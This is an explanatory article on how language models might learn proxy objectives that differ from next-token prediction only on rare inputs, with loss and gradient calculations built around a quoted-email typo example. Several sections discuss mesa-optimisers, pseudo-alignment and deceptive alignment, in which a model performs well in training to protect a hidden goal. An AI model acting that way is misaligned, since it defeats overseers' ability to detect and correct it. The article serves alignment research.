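# Proxy objectives that differ from next-token prediction only on rare inputs, and how weakly training corrects them

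## What does it mean for a model to follow a proxy instead of predicting the next token?

A proxy is a rule or goal that a model has learned in place of the one its training scores, and that gives the same results on most of the training data. A large language model is trained to predict the next token, a small piece of text, but this doesn't guarantee that the finished model computes a prediction. It may instead compute something similar, such as what a well-educated person would have written, which matches the actual text almost everywhere. According to an argument from AI safety research, training corrects such a proxy only weakly. The model is penalized only on the rare inputs where the proxy differs from the correct prediction, so the average push to change is tiny, and further training may leave the proxy in place. The argument applies to harmless shortcuts as well as hidden goals.

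### How training scores a language model

Before training, software splits a large body of text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens, called the context, to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She poured the tea into the", a model might give "cup" a probability of 0.5 and spread the rest over "pot", "mug", "sink" and thousands of less likely tokens. If the next token in the text is "cup", the model's score for that position depends only on the 0.5.

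That score is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the training text. For N tokens x₁ to x_N, each with its context c, and a model with parameters θ, the formula is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(xₜ | cₜ).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 6.9 when it is 0.001. The loss cannot reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable and "mug" would have been a good continuation too. Even the best possible predictor, which gives each token a probability equal to how often it follows that context, has some loss. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds this predictor's, and it is the only part that training can remove.

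Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. At each step, the training program subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters: θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the step size. Computing the gradient over the whole text at every step would take far too long, so each step averages the gradients from a batch of tokens. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the batch at about 500,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 3.2 million for GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. The hardware processes a batch in pieces and changes the parameters only after adding up all the gradients, so a single token in a GPT-3 batch contributes only one of the roughly 3.2 million errors averaged into each update.

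The phrase "next-token prediction" is slightly misleading because the loss averages over all positions. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, later positions use the results of computations at earlier ones, so training shapes those earlier computations partly to improve later predictions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post that GPT-4 mostly drafted under human curation, infers that a model can give up some accuracy on one token to gain more on later ones. This is plausible for a model of limited capacity, but such a trade still lowers the average loss, so it does not count as following a proxy.

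### Base objectives, learned optimisers and proxies

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls the criterion by which training selects a model the base objective. For a language model in its main phase of training, this is the cross-entropy loss on next tokens. Some models may also have an objective of their own. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A neural network that training has turned into an optimiser is a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer". Training selects it for its outputs, regardless of the internal objective that produced them, so that objective can differ from the base objective.

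Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The base objective rewards it for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent still navigates well, but it goes to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such an optimiser pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data, but not robustly on other data. The rare-gradient argument needs a slightly looser definition, in which the proxy only has to perform well on the training data, because the proxies it concerns already incur a little extra loss during training.

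A proxy doesn't have to be a goal. As the same paper points out, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimising for anything, and a trained network may likewise carry out a fixed procedure with no internal search. One language model could store the rule of thumb "where a word is nearly a common word, predict the common word" as an association in its parameters, while another could search through possible continuations for the best-written one. If the two give the same probabilities, they get the same loss on every token. Their internal workings affect which parameters a correction would move, but not how often an error occurs to prompt a correction, which is what the gradient argument is about.

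Good performance at prediction leaves the inside of a model quite open, as a list by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, shows. A powerful language model, they suggest, might turn out to be any of these:

- a loose collection of heuristics
- a model of which tokens tend to follow which
- a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans
- an agent that optimises proxies such as the grammaticality of sentences
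- an agent that minimises its own cross-entropy loss
- an agent that maximises its predictive accuracy over the long run
- a deceptive agent that seeks power in the world
- a general inductor, which weighs many hypotheses about where its data come from
- a predictive model of the world

The grammaticality agent is a proxy-follower in the strict sense because it has a goal. It would predict edited prose well and chat logs badly. The 2023 paper sets this kind of agent aside for highly capable models, on the expectation that more training can eventually close the gap between such proxies and actual prediction. The rare-gradient argument casts doubt on that expectation.

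### A model that predicts the competent writer

Grammaticality is a crude proxy and fails often. A closer proxy is to predict what a competent writer would put next, whatever the text actually contains. This gives the same predictions as next-token prediction on an edited news article, but the two can differ on text with typos. Suppose a customer emails a shop, "Please cancle my order form Tuesday", and the shop's reply quotes the message in full underneath. A model predicting the next token should expect the quote to repeat both mistakes, while a model following the proxy would predict "cancel" and "from". Both mistakes swap neighbouring letters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists such transpositions as one of four basic kinds of typing error, alongside replacement, insertion and deletion, and ranks typos among the most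 common noise in user-written text.

When "cancle" first appears, following the proxy doesn't increase the model's loss. Nobody could have foreseen the misspelling, so the best possible predictor gives it only the low rate at which people make it. Competent writers make mistakes too, so assume the proxy assigns the same rate. The predictions differ when the line is quoted. Mail software copies text exactly, and the context now contains the misspelling, so the best predictor might give "cancle" (treated as one token) a probability of 0.95. It doesn't go higher because people who retype a sentence often correct it. The earlier misspelling doesn't affect the proxy's prediction, which still favours "cancel" and gives "cancle" 0.001. If the quotation is verbatim, the loss at that position is 0.05 nats for the best predictor and 6.9 nats for the proxy.

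The divergence set is the set of inputs on which following the proxy gives different predictions from the best next-token predictor. Here, it consists of the contexts in which the next token in a verbatim copy of a garbled or mistaken passage is one of the mistakes. The rest of the quotation is outside the set, because the proxy and the best predictor both predict "my" and "order" where those words appear. The share, ε, is the fraction of training tokens whose context is in the divergence set. The encounter count, εN, is the number of such tokens in training, where N is the total number of training tokens.

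Real models have behaved somewhat like this. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry told a model to repeat its input and gave examples of sentences repeated exactly. The last sentence contained a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", and the test was whether the model gave more probability to the mistaken word or the corrected one. Larger models corrected the mistake more often than small ones, which typically copied it. The trend was stronger in two model series that had been further trained on human ratings. Some series recovered a little at the largest sizes, but only DeepMind's Chinchilla was more accurate at its largest size than at its smallest. On the same task, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, all improved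 as they reasoned for longer.

The results are consistent with models following the proxy, but they don't establish that models do. McKenzie and colleagues suggest, as one hypothesis, that larger models have a stronger prior towards grammatical sentences. But an excellent next-token predictor might also give "prios" a lower probability if writers of similar passages in its training text often corrected what they copied.

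More recent work on copying is also mixed evidence. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, code and random keys exactly. The models sometimes switched mid-passage to a plausible but wrong token. In Qwen3-8B, the one model examined for this, the correct token typically scored only slightly below its strongest competitor. A model that firmly followed the competent-writer rule should score the correct token far below its competitor when the word is garbled, so the small gaps look more like unreliable copying. Other failures have nothing to do with fluent writing, because a competent writer would have no reason to change the strings being copied. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. Given 300 identical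 characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped early and sometimes returned nothing. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes similar trouble with strings of two symbols, which persisted in Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on the copying task.

Models that read images of text offer a cleaner analogy. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) highlighted single words on a page and asked the model Qwen3-VL-4B to read them. When they scrambled a word's inner letters, the model returned the original word 4.9% of the time. When they replaced the letters at random, it never did. The model restored words only when the altered text was still close to the original, as a model following the proxy would. The analogy is limited, because transcribing an image is a different task from continuing a text, and the model read most of the scrambled words as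 written.

### How often training meets the divergence

"Rare" can mean several things, which we can distinguish by counting how many times the model encounters such inputs during training. For scale, *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a pair of language models named Metis-1.6, gives a training text of about 805 billion tokens and 219,280 optimiser steps for one of the two models, which works out at roughly 3.7 million tokens a step.

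Suppose first that the divergence set never occurs in training, as with the red doors or a collection of text from which someone has removed every copied mistake. The share and the encounter count are then both zero, and so is the gradient from the divergence set. The proxy and the best predictor have identical losses on the training text, so training on that text can favour one over the other only through inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

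A share of one in a hundred billion gives about eight encounters in the whole Metis run, on average some 27,000 steps apart. The training text then contains evidence against the proxy, but whether training corrects it depends on what the model retains from a few corrections separated by billions of other tokens.

If the proxy diverges from next-token prediction on one token in a million, training meets the divergence about 800,000 times, or between three and four times in an average step, so nearly every step includes a correction. Copied mistakes in emails and forum replies plausibly occur about this often, since typos and quotation are both common, though one in a million is only an illustrative figure. A longer run on the same kind of text would raise the number of encounters in proportion without changing the share. A tiny share can therefore mean eight encounters or 800,000, and citing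 only the share hides that difference.

Averages over a whole run can also hide changes between training phases. Metis-1.6 was trained on a broad mixture of web text, books, scientific articles and code for 68.9% of its tokens, then on more mathematics and science, and for the last 5% on curated material such as formal proofs and reference works. If quoted emails appear mostly in the web text, their share of the data could fall close to zero in the last phase even though the encounter count for the run is large.

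### Tail tokens and rare contexts

The divergence set is a set of contexts, and a rare context is easy to confuse with a rare token. A rare token, or tail token, is a vocabulary item that is seldom the correct next token anywhere in the training text. For example, if a vocabulary has a separate item for the surname "Cholmondeley", that item is a tail token, even though it may follow a common context such as "Dear Mr".

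Another contest task from McKenzie and colleagues has a rare context followed by a common token. The prompt contains an instruction to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The word "heavy" appears countless times in any model's training data, but the preceding text is unusual because it calls for "heavy" where the proverb has "fonder". Most of the model series in the contest got worse at this task as the models got larger.

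The customer's email is mostly like the proverb. "Cancle" might split into unusual tokens, depending on the vocabulary, but "form" is a common word used where "from" should be. Counting token frequencies wouldn't reveal the problem with "form" or "heavy", because both are common. For the same reason, a training loss that gave extra weight to infrequent tokens would help with "Cholmondeley" but not with the copied "form".

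## Why might training stop at a proxy, and who holds that it does?

The argument that training can leave a proxy in place has five steps, and each raises a question that calculation or experiment can help to answer:

1. Early in training, a language model learns a proxy instead of full next-token prediction. One reason might be that the proxy is simpler, so the question is when that simplicity outweighs its rare errors.
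2. The proxy gives the same predictions as the best next-token predictor on almost all of the training text. How rare the exceptions have to be depends on how often something must appear in the text before a model learns it.
3. Only the exceptions produce a gradient that favours prediction over the proxy. Researchers can test this by training models on data in which a proxy fails on a known, small share of examples, or by giving the exceptions more weight in the loss.
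4. Because the exceptions are rare, the expected gradient against the proxy is tiny. The expected gradient is the average, over the training text, of the parameter change that each token calls for, and a calculation can show how small it is.
5. The proxy therefore stays. This follows only if a small gradient makes correction slow and if further training doesn't remove the remaining errors anyway.

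The argument combines points from several discussions, most of which concern agents with goals rather than predictors of text. Evan Hubinger and colleagues explain why training data may fail to single out the base objective and why proxies might develop first. Hubinger added a point about diminishing returns in a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Although he supplied most of the argument's parts, he leans against the conclusion that language models stop at a proxy for prediction. In the talk, he suggests that predicting text may be a simple enough aim for training to reach easily. In a 2023 paper on predictive models, he, Jermyn and others expect more training to close the gap between the proxy and prediction in highly capable models.

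### When the data fit more than one objective

Training data often contain too little information to identify a single objective, a problem that Hubinger and colleagues call unidentifiability. Many objectives then earn the same score in training, and most of them would diverge from the base objective on new data. The researchers therefore expect most learned optimisers that do well in training to be pseudo-aligned.

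Hubinger's talk uses an image classifier to illustrate the problem. In its training data, every example of one class is blue and has one shape, and every example of the other is red and has a different shape. The classifier can therefore sort by colour or by shape without making an error. Tests with the colours swapped show that it learned to sort by colour. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the preference for colour came from the inductive bias of the training process.

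Sometimes the data contain the missing information, but training can't use it. In an example from the 2019 paper, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns the lamp on, and the base objective rewards light. An agent that values light and an agent that values pressing the button both press as often as they can. Because the reward arrives only after the delay, an observer could work out that it comes from the lamp, not the button press. But training scores only the agents' behavior, which is the same for both.

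The training text contains some copied mistakes, so the model that predicts what a competent writer would write has a slightly higher loss than one that predicts the actual next token. The ambiguity is therefore only partial, because the better predictor can be identified from the data. The rare-gradient argument holds only if training makes too little use of this evidence to correct the proxy.

A model can also be slightly wrong in many ways. One model might correct copied typos, another might drop a word that the original writer typed twice, and a third might tidy the punctuation in quotations. Each would have almost the same loss as the best predictor. This resembles the paper's point about the number of pseudo-aligned objectives, except that these errors all slightly increase the training loss.

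### Why a proxy might come first

A proxy can save an agent from having to work out, in every new situation, which actions serve the base objective. Training can do some of that work in advance by giving the agent intermediate aims that usually lead to the right result, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as a form of pre-computation. Their example is evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who value food and company and dislike pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Even an imperfect proxy can be worth using if its link to the base objective is fairly stable. The saving grows with the complexity of the environment, because there is more to work out.

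This trade-off is milder for language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to process each token, and predicting "cancel" from general knowledge of spelling takes less computation than also checking whether the line is a quotation, finding the original and judging whether the copy is exact. But a predictor doesn't have to trace a long chain of causes from an action to a distant result, because training compares each prediction with the token that follows. The proxy saves only a check on the context, which a large model may easily have the capacity for.

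The order in which abilities develop could also favour proxies. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to lower the loss given the current values of all the others, so a component that helps only in combination with others brings no benefit until those others exist. Hubinger and colleagues infer that components with few dependencies tend to develop first. To pursue a proxy, an agent needs to know how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective, it may also need to know how the proxy affects the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a system might first become good at pursuing proxies and then possibly become better aligned. This informal argument concerns the order of development and gives no reason why the system would never reach the later stage.

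In the quoted email example, it is unclear even whether a model would learn to copy or to correct first. A model seems to need to recognise quotations before it can learn that exact ones preserve mistakes, so it would learn this late. But copying an earlier word requires no knowledge of spelling, so a model could learn to copy first and correct later. The contest results on repeated sentences fit this second order somewhat better, because larger models corrected more often. That evidence is indirect, since it compares models of different sizes rather than stages in one model's training.

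### Diminishing returns to a better proxy

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* offers a reason why progress beyond a proxy might slow once a model has learned it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in CoinRun, a simple video game, but the coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin would expose the error, but if it rarely moved, an agent that wants the coin would score only slightly better than one that goes right. Hubinger argues that each further improvement to a proxy improves performance less than the last. The agent also has much to learn about how the world works, and he expects most early performance gains to come from that.

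The same pattern holds for a language model if every failure adds about the same amount to the loss. Reducing a proxy's failures from 100 per thousand tokens to 10 prevents 90, and reducing them from 10 to 1 prevents nine. Going from one failure per thousand tokens to one per million prevents less than one per thousand, though this last improvement may be the one that distinguishes the proxy from next-token prediction.

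Hubinger speaks of gradient descent "allocating resources" between improving the proxy and improving the model's understanding of the world. This metaphor can mislead, because gradient descent has no fixed budget to divide among improvements. It changes all the parameters at each step, so a large gain in one place doesn't by itself delay a small gain in another. It can if both improvements need the same parameters, or if the model is too small for both. Training may also end before the smaller improvement builds up. Diminishing returns show that perfecting a proxy would lower the loss only slightly, but showing that training won't perfect it requires a further argument.

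Hubinger limits the point to complex objectives. He calls the aim of pre-training, the main phase in which a language model learns to predict text, extremely simple: "just predict the world". Gradient descent might therefore give the model this aim without a long series of refinements. He is not certain, because prediction can still be quite complex. He also thinks the difficulty could return when developers fine-tune the model, training it further to win human approval.

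"Predict the next token" is a simple aim, but doing it well requires knowing many facts about text, including what happens to typos in quoted emails. A model could have exactly this aim and lack one of those facts, so its mistake would come from ignorance rather than a different goal. If it gave the typo "cancle" the same low probability as a model with the wrong aim, its loss would be the same. The simplicity of the aim is therefore a good reason to doubt that a language model has a rival goal, but a weaker reason to expect its rare errors to disappear.

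### What the model learns about its training objective

In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that, with enough training in varied environments, a learned optimiser will eventually have to represent the base objective in full. They distinguish two main ways this could happen. The model may internalise the base objective, meaning that training changes the model's own objective until the two match. Or it may merely model the base objective, learning what it is as it learns other facts, while its own objective remains different.

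A language model could do the second without any hidden goal. For example, it might read machine learning textbooks and then correctly explain that a good next-token predictor should reproduce the mistakes in an exact quotation. But the proxy still determines its prediction unless this knowledge also raises the probability it assigns to "cancle" in the quoted email.

The paper also describes an intermediate possibility, in which training links the model's objective to its knowledge of the base objective. Hubinger's talk compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This simple rule normally leads the duckling to its mother, but it fails if the duckling sees a human first. Such a link can therefore also be a proxy, with its own rare failures that training would have to correct.

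Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the base objective and performs well in training only to protect a different goal. This is a special case, because a model that deceives perfectly makes the same predictions as an honest one throughout training, so its hidden goal causes no errors for training to correct. The model that predicts what a competent writer would write does make a few errors, so training weakly corrects it. Arguments that a deceptive goal would survive training therefore do not automatically apply to it.

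The 2019 paper comes closest to the rare-gradient argument when it discusses whether modelling or internalisation happens first. That depends partly on how quickly the model figures out the base objective and partly on how much training changes the model after each mistake. The paper remarks that current methods based on gradient descent would change the model only slightly after any given mistake. This is true of one mistake in a large batch of tokens, but the remark doesn't address the combined effect of hundreds of thousands of slight changes.

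A correction may also leave the underlying rule unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an update after a mistake could improve an agent's planning, so that it no longer makes detectable mistakes, without bringing its objective any closer to the base objective. In the email example, after seeing several copies of "cancle", the model might learn that people repeat this particular misspelling and go on correcting all the others. Its loss would fall a little and the divergence set would shrink, but the model would keep the general rule with one exception. Enough such exceptions could make the proxy very hard to distinguish from next-token prediction on the training text.

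### Does it matter what the model learned first?

An early proxy matters at the end of training only if the order of learning affects the result. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* calls this path dependence. With high path dependence, runs of the same training process can produce very different models, because what each model learns depends on what it learned earlier. With low path dependence, all runs reach essentially the same solution, roughly the simplest one that fits the data, regardless of how they began.

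The talk cites evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT repeatedly on the same data, some of the resulting models generalised in nearly the same way and others very differently. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, one run may succeed while another with the same set-up learns almost nothing. The evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", in which a network trained on an arithmetic task memorises its training examples early and only much later learns the exact algorithm, which also works on new examples. Other research compared training a network by gradient descent with drawing parameters at random until some performed well, and found that the two methods produced particular solutions with broadly similar probabilities. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but takes both possibilities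 seriously, along with cases in between.

Low path dependence counts against the rare-gradient argument. If all runs end at the same solution, it doesn't matter that the proxy was learned first. Nor can the proxy be selected as the simplest of several solutions that fit equally well, because its rare errors make it fit slightly worse. It could still survive if training favored simplicity enough to outweigh a little extra loss, but then its survival would be explained by simplicity rather than by the small gradient the argument relies on.

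High path dependence makes the argument more plausible, since later components might build on the proxy and make it harder to replace. The BERT results offer only limited support for this, because the models differed in how they generalised beyond their fine-tuning data, where training had put no pressure on them to agree. For the rare-gradient argument to hold, differences must persist on inputs that do occur in training, even though training penalises those differences. Grokking doesn't settle the matter either, because the network already answers its training examples correctly before it finds the general algorithm, so the late change doesn't correct errors that training was penalising.

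### Reasons to expect prediction to win

Gradient descent lowers the loss, and the better predictor has a lower loss, which is by itself a strong reason to expect training to move towards prediction. A local search can still get stuck, but anyone who expects that here should be able to describe the obstacle. Otherwise the reasoning would rule out too much. For instance, it would suggest that a model that starts by tracking which words occur together could never learn to use their meanings, since it would have no grasp of meaning for training to improve.

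Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care only about reproduction, which shows that selection for a result need not create a desire for that result. It doesn't show that errors persist when training measures and penalises them directly. An agent that chooses its own actions may also never enter the part of a maze where it would discover a better reward, but a language model in pre-training can't avoid the situations in which its proxy fails. Its predictions don't determine what comes next in the training text, so it is still trained on the copied mistakes.

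A forum post, *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, takes this line of thought furthest. It claims that a large language model is built for next-token prediction and that "Every part of it has been relentlessly optimized to contribute to this task". The post allows that such a model may have goals, but only as a consequence of predicting tokens. Even if every part does contribute, however, a part could still be following a proxy that helps prediction on 999,999 tokens in a million and fails on the remaining one, despite having been optimised for prediction throughout training.

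Language models also receive unusually frequent feedback, far more than an agent that gets a single reward at the end of a maze. Another post, *LLMs are trained to assume their output is perfect*, explains that this is possible because of causal masking, which prevents each position from using the tokens that come after it. The model can therefore make a prediction at every position in a passage at once, and training can score them all, so a passage of 1,024 characters takes one step instead of 1,024.

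Most of this feedback doesn't distinguish the proxy from next-token prediction. A model pursuing either objective would predict "order" equally well in the quoted email, so training on that word a billion more times would favour neither.

This answer works for comparing two finished models, but training adjusts one unfinished model, which is also imperfect on ordinary text. Updates from ordinary text change parameters that also affect the model's behavior on the rare inputs. For example, a competent writer would copy a customer's surname or order number exactly, so these tokens are outside the divergence set. But learning to copy them better could strengthen a general copying ability, which would then reproduce "cancle" too. Training on edited prose could have the opposite effect by strengthening the tendency to correct spelling. Step 3 correctly identifies the tokens on which the proxy has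 a higher loss, but it is too strong, because training on other tokens can also change the proxy.

Another objection is that a model may understand the training objective before it has any settled goal. Training would then be unlikely to build and maintain a separate proxy, because it could connect the model's behaviour to a concept the model already has. That concept could be inaccurate at first. For example, a model might aim to follow instructions within ethical limits but misunderstand some of those limits. Because the model is pursuing its best understanding of the objective, improving that understanding also improves its aim.

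This objection is more persuasive for fine-tuning than for pre-training. By the time developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, it has already been trained on a lot of text about instructions and ethics. Pre-training has no earlier phase to supply the concept of next-token prediction, so the model has to learn the concept and the ability together. The objection also relies on training examples in which the proxy and the base objective require different outputs, so its strength depends on how many such examples there are and how far each one moves the parameters.

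## How small is the gradient from a rare divergence?

If a model predicts as well as possible everywhere except on the divergence set, where it follows the proxy, the size of the gradient depends on the share ε, how wrong the proxy is when it fails, and how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters. No real model is like this, but the assumption makes the gradient easy to calculate, and we can drop it afterwards.

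### The excess loss

For a context c, let p*(v | c) be the true probability that token v comes next, and p_θ(v | c) the probability that the model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the extra loss that the model's probabilities cause at that context, on average over the tokens that could follow:

KL(c) = Σ_v p*(v | c) log [p*(v | c) / p_θ(v | c)].

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Its average over all contexts is the excess loss. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove the same identity for whole documents, where the total loss equals the entropy of the text, which no model can remove, plus the KL divergence. Since the model here has a KL divergence of zero outside the divergence set,

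excess loss = ε × K,

where K is the average KL divergence on the divergence set.

In the quoted email, the best predictor gave "cancle" a probability of 0.95 and the proxy gave it 0.001. Suppose the best predictor gives "cancel" 0.04, the proxy gives it 0.989, and they agree on the remaining 0.01. The proxy's loss is then 6.9 nats higher than the best predictor's when the quotation is exact, and 3.2 nats lower when the writer has corrected the typo. Weighting the two cases by their true probabilities gives a KL divergence of about 6.4 nats. If such contexts make up one token in a million, the excess loss averages 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token.

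### The gradient on the outputs

A language model's last layer produces a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits, z, into probabilities by taking exp(z_v) for each token and dividing by the sum over the vocabulary. If the token that actually comes next is y, the loss changes with each logit at the rate

∂loss/∂z_v = p_θ(v | c) − 1 if v = y, and p_θ(v | c) otherwise,

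a standard result that *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) derives for a simple classifier. Averaging over the tokens that could come next gives p_θ(v | c) − p*(v | c), the predicted minus the true probability. In the email this is −0.949 for "cancle", +0.949 for "cancel" and zero for everything else, so gradient descent raises the first logit and lowers the second by the same amount.

The Euclidean length of this gradient is 1.34. The maximum possible is √2, or about 1.41, which occurs when the two distributions each put all their probability on a different token, so the gradient has one entry of 1 and one of −1.

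One might expect a rare error to make up for its rarity by being severe. In the excess loss it can, since K has no upper limit. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.001 to 10⁻¹², the loss on it rises from 6.9 nats to 27.6. But the gradient on the correct token's logit only goes from −0.999 to almost exactly −1. The loss does become very steep as a function of the probability itself, with a slope of −1/p. However, the probability of a token that the model has almost ruled out barely responds to its logit, and this cancels the steepness. (Losses other than the logarithm can behave differently.)

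A more confident error is therefore harder to remove, because the logits must move further and each encounter supplies about the same gradient. According to a lemma in *DV-Lens* (2026), changing every logit by at most h changes the loss on a token by at most 2h. Removing a loss of 27.6 nats thus requires moving at least one logit by at least 13.8, whereas 3.5 could be enough for a loss of 6.9.

### The gradient on the parameters

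Training changes parameters, not logits. Let J(c) be the table of rates at which each logit changes with each parameter at context c. By the chain rule, the expected gradient is the average of J(c)ᵀ(p_θ − p*) over all contexts. Every context outside the divergence set contributes zero, so

length of expected gradient ≤ √2 × ε × S,

where S is the sensitivity of the logits to the parameters, meaning the largest factor by which J(c)ᵀ can lengthen a vector anywhere in the divergence set.

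For the last layer's weights, S is the length of the hidden vector that summarises the context, because each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector. If the length is 50, one encounter gives these weights a gradient of at most 71, and at a share of 10⁻⁹ the average is at most 7.1 × 10⁻⁸. For earlier layers, S has no fixed limit, since it depends on the current parameters and changes during training.

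The expected gradient can also be much smaller than the bound, because gradients from different encounters may point in different directions. Training on one garbled email raises the probability of "cancle", while training on another raises the probability of "form" in place of "from". The parts of these gradients that concern particular spellings have little in common, but the part that strengthens exact copying in quotations is similar each time and adds up. If half of the encounters produced gradients in the opposite direction, the average could be zero however large each gradient was.

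The bound is the exact form of steps 3 and 4 of the argument. The same proportionality holds for rare tokens, whose input vectors get a gradient only when those tokens appear in the text. *TIDE* (2026) calculates that in a run of 200 billion tokens, the rarest tokens in the vocabulary get about a millionth of the gradient signal that common ones get.

### A training run of ten trillion tokens

Suppose a run uses 10¹³ tokens in batches of 4 million, about as large as those of Metis-1.6, which makes 2.5 million steps. If each error costs 10 nats, three different shares give these figures:

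| Share ε | Encounters in the run | How often | Excess loss (nats per token) | Longest possible expected logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | 4 per batch | 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 | 1 per 250 batches | 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 1 per run | 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |

At a share of 10⁻⁹, about one batch in 250 contains direct evidence against the proxy. That evidence adds at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the batch's average logit gradient. The other batches add nothing, so the expected gradient of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ is a long-run average that never occurs at any single step. These figures describe the gradient before the optimiser acts on it. Most language models train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient, and *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) shows that this can distort what a model learns from rare events.

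An excess loss of 10⁻⁸ nats would be too small to notice on a training curve. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) ignored loss differences of up to 0.01 nats, a million times as large, when judging whether two batch sizes gave similar results. Held-out text is little help, since 100 million tokens would have only about a 10% chance of containing a divergence.

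At a share of 10⁻¹³, the expected number of encounters in the run is one. If encounters are independent, the run has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of containing none, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of more. Real encounters tend to cluster. For example, if twenty people quote a garbled message in one discussion, that produces twenty encounters. For the same expected number, clustering makes a run more likely to contain none.

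### Small errors on common text

A real model also makes errors outside the divergence set, most of them slight. Slight errors produce a gradient that is large relative to the loss they add. When the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, the loss grows with the square of the gap between them, while the logit gradient grows in proportion to the gap.

If every token in the training text has two equally likely continuations, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.50007 and 0.49993, the excess loss is 10⁻⁸ nats per token, the same as in the middle row of the table. But the logit gradient at each token has a length of 10⁻⁴, and if these gradients all point in the same direction, their average has that length too. That is about 70,000 times the largest possible average from the rare divergence. Gradient descent would correct this small error on common text long before it made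 much progress in correcting the proxy.

This protects the proxy only for a time, because the gradient from the common errors fades as training corrects them. The protection lasts longer if the model can't correct both kinds of error at once. Suppose that copying "cancle" in quotations requires weakening a general tendency towards standard spelling, which slightly worsens predictions on edited prose. Training then stops where the two gradients cancel. In the example with two equally likely continuations, a gap of only 10⁻⁹ between the true and predicted probabilities would balance a rare gradient of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, if the sensitivities are alike, so the correction would stop almost immediately. If the model has parameters that affect predictions on quotations but not on edited prose, nothing cancels the rare gradient. The size of that gradient may therefore matter less than whether the model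 can correct the rare error without worsening common predictions.

The copied "form" shows how many other contexts can share the same parameters. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the gradient on a token's output weights into two terms. One sums the hidden vectors of all contexts, weighted by the model's probability for the token in each, and the other sums the hidden vectors of only the contexts where the token came next. For "form", nearly everything in both terms comes from tax forms, application forms and the verb. The few garbled emails can affect the outcome only to the extent that their hidden vectors differ from the ones in these common contexts.

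### Noise from unpredictable text

Even a perfect predictor has a non-zero gradient at most tokens. If a coin toss decides whether "cup" or "mug" comes next and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the logit gradient at that position has a length of 0.71 whichever word appears. It points in opposite directions for the two words, so it averages to zero, but not in any one batch. Training can't remove this noise, because it comes from the text. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), which concerns repeated training on limited data, reports that predictable tokens soon reach almost zero loss and contribute less and less to learning, while the loss on unpredictable tokens can even rise.

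In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient noise scale, which is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It equals the batch size at which the noise in a batch's gradient is as long as the average gradient. In GPT-style models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, it rose to about a million tokens. At that value, the noise in a single token's gradient is about a thousand times as long as the average gradient over all text.

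In a real run, if an encounter's gradient is about as long as the noise from an ordinary token and encounters make up 10⁻⁹ of tokens, their contribution is roughly a millionth of the average gradient. Only about one batch in 250 contains an encounter, and even in that batch the noise is about 2,000 times as long as the encounter's contribution.

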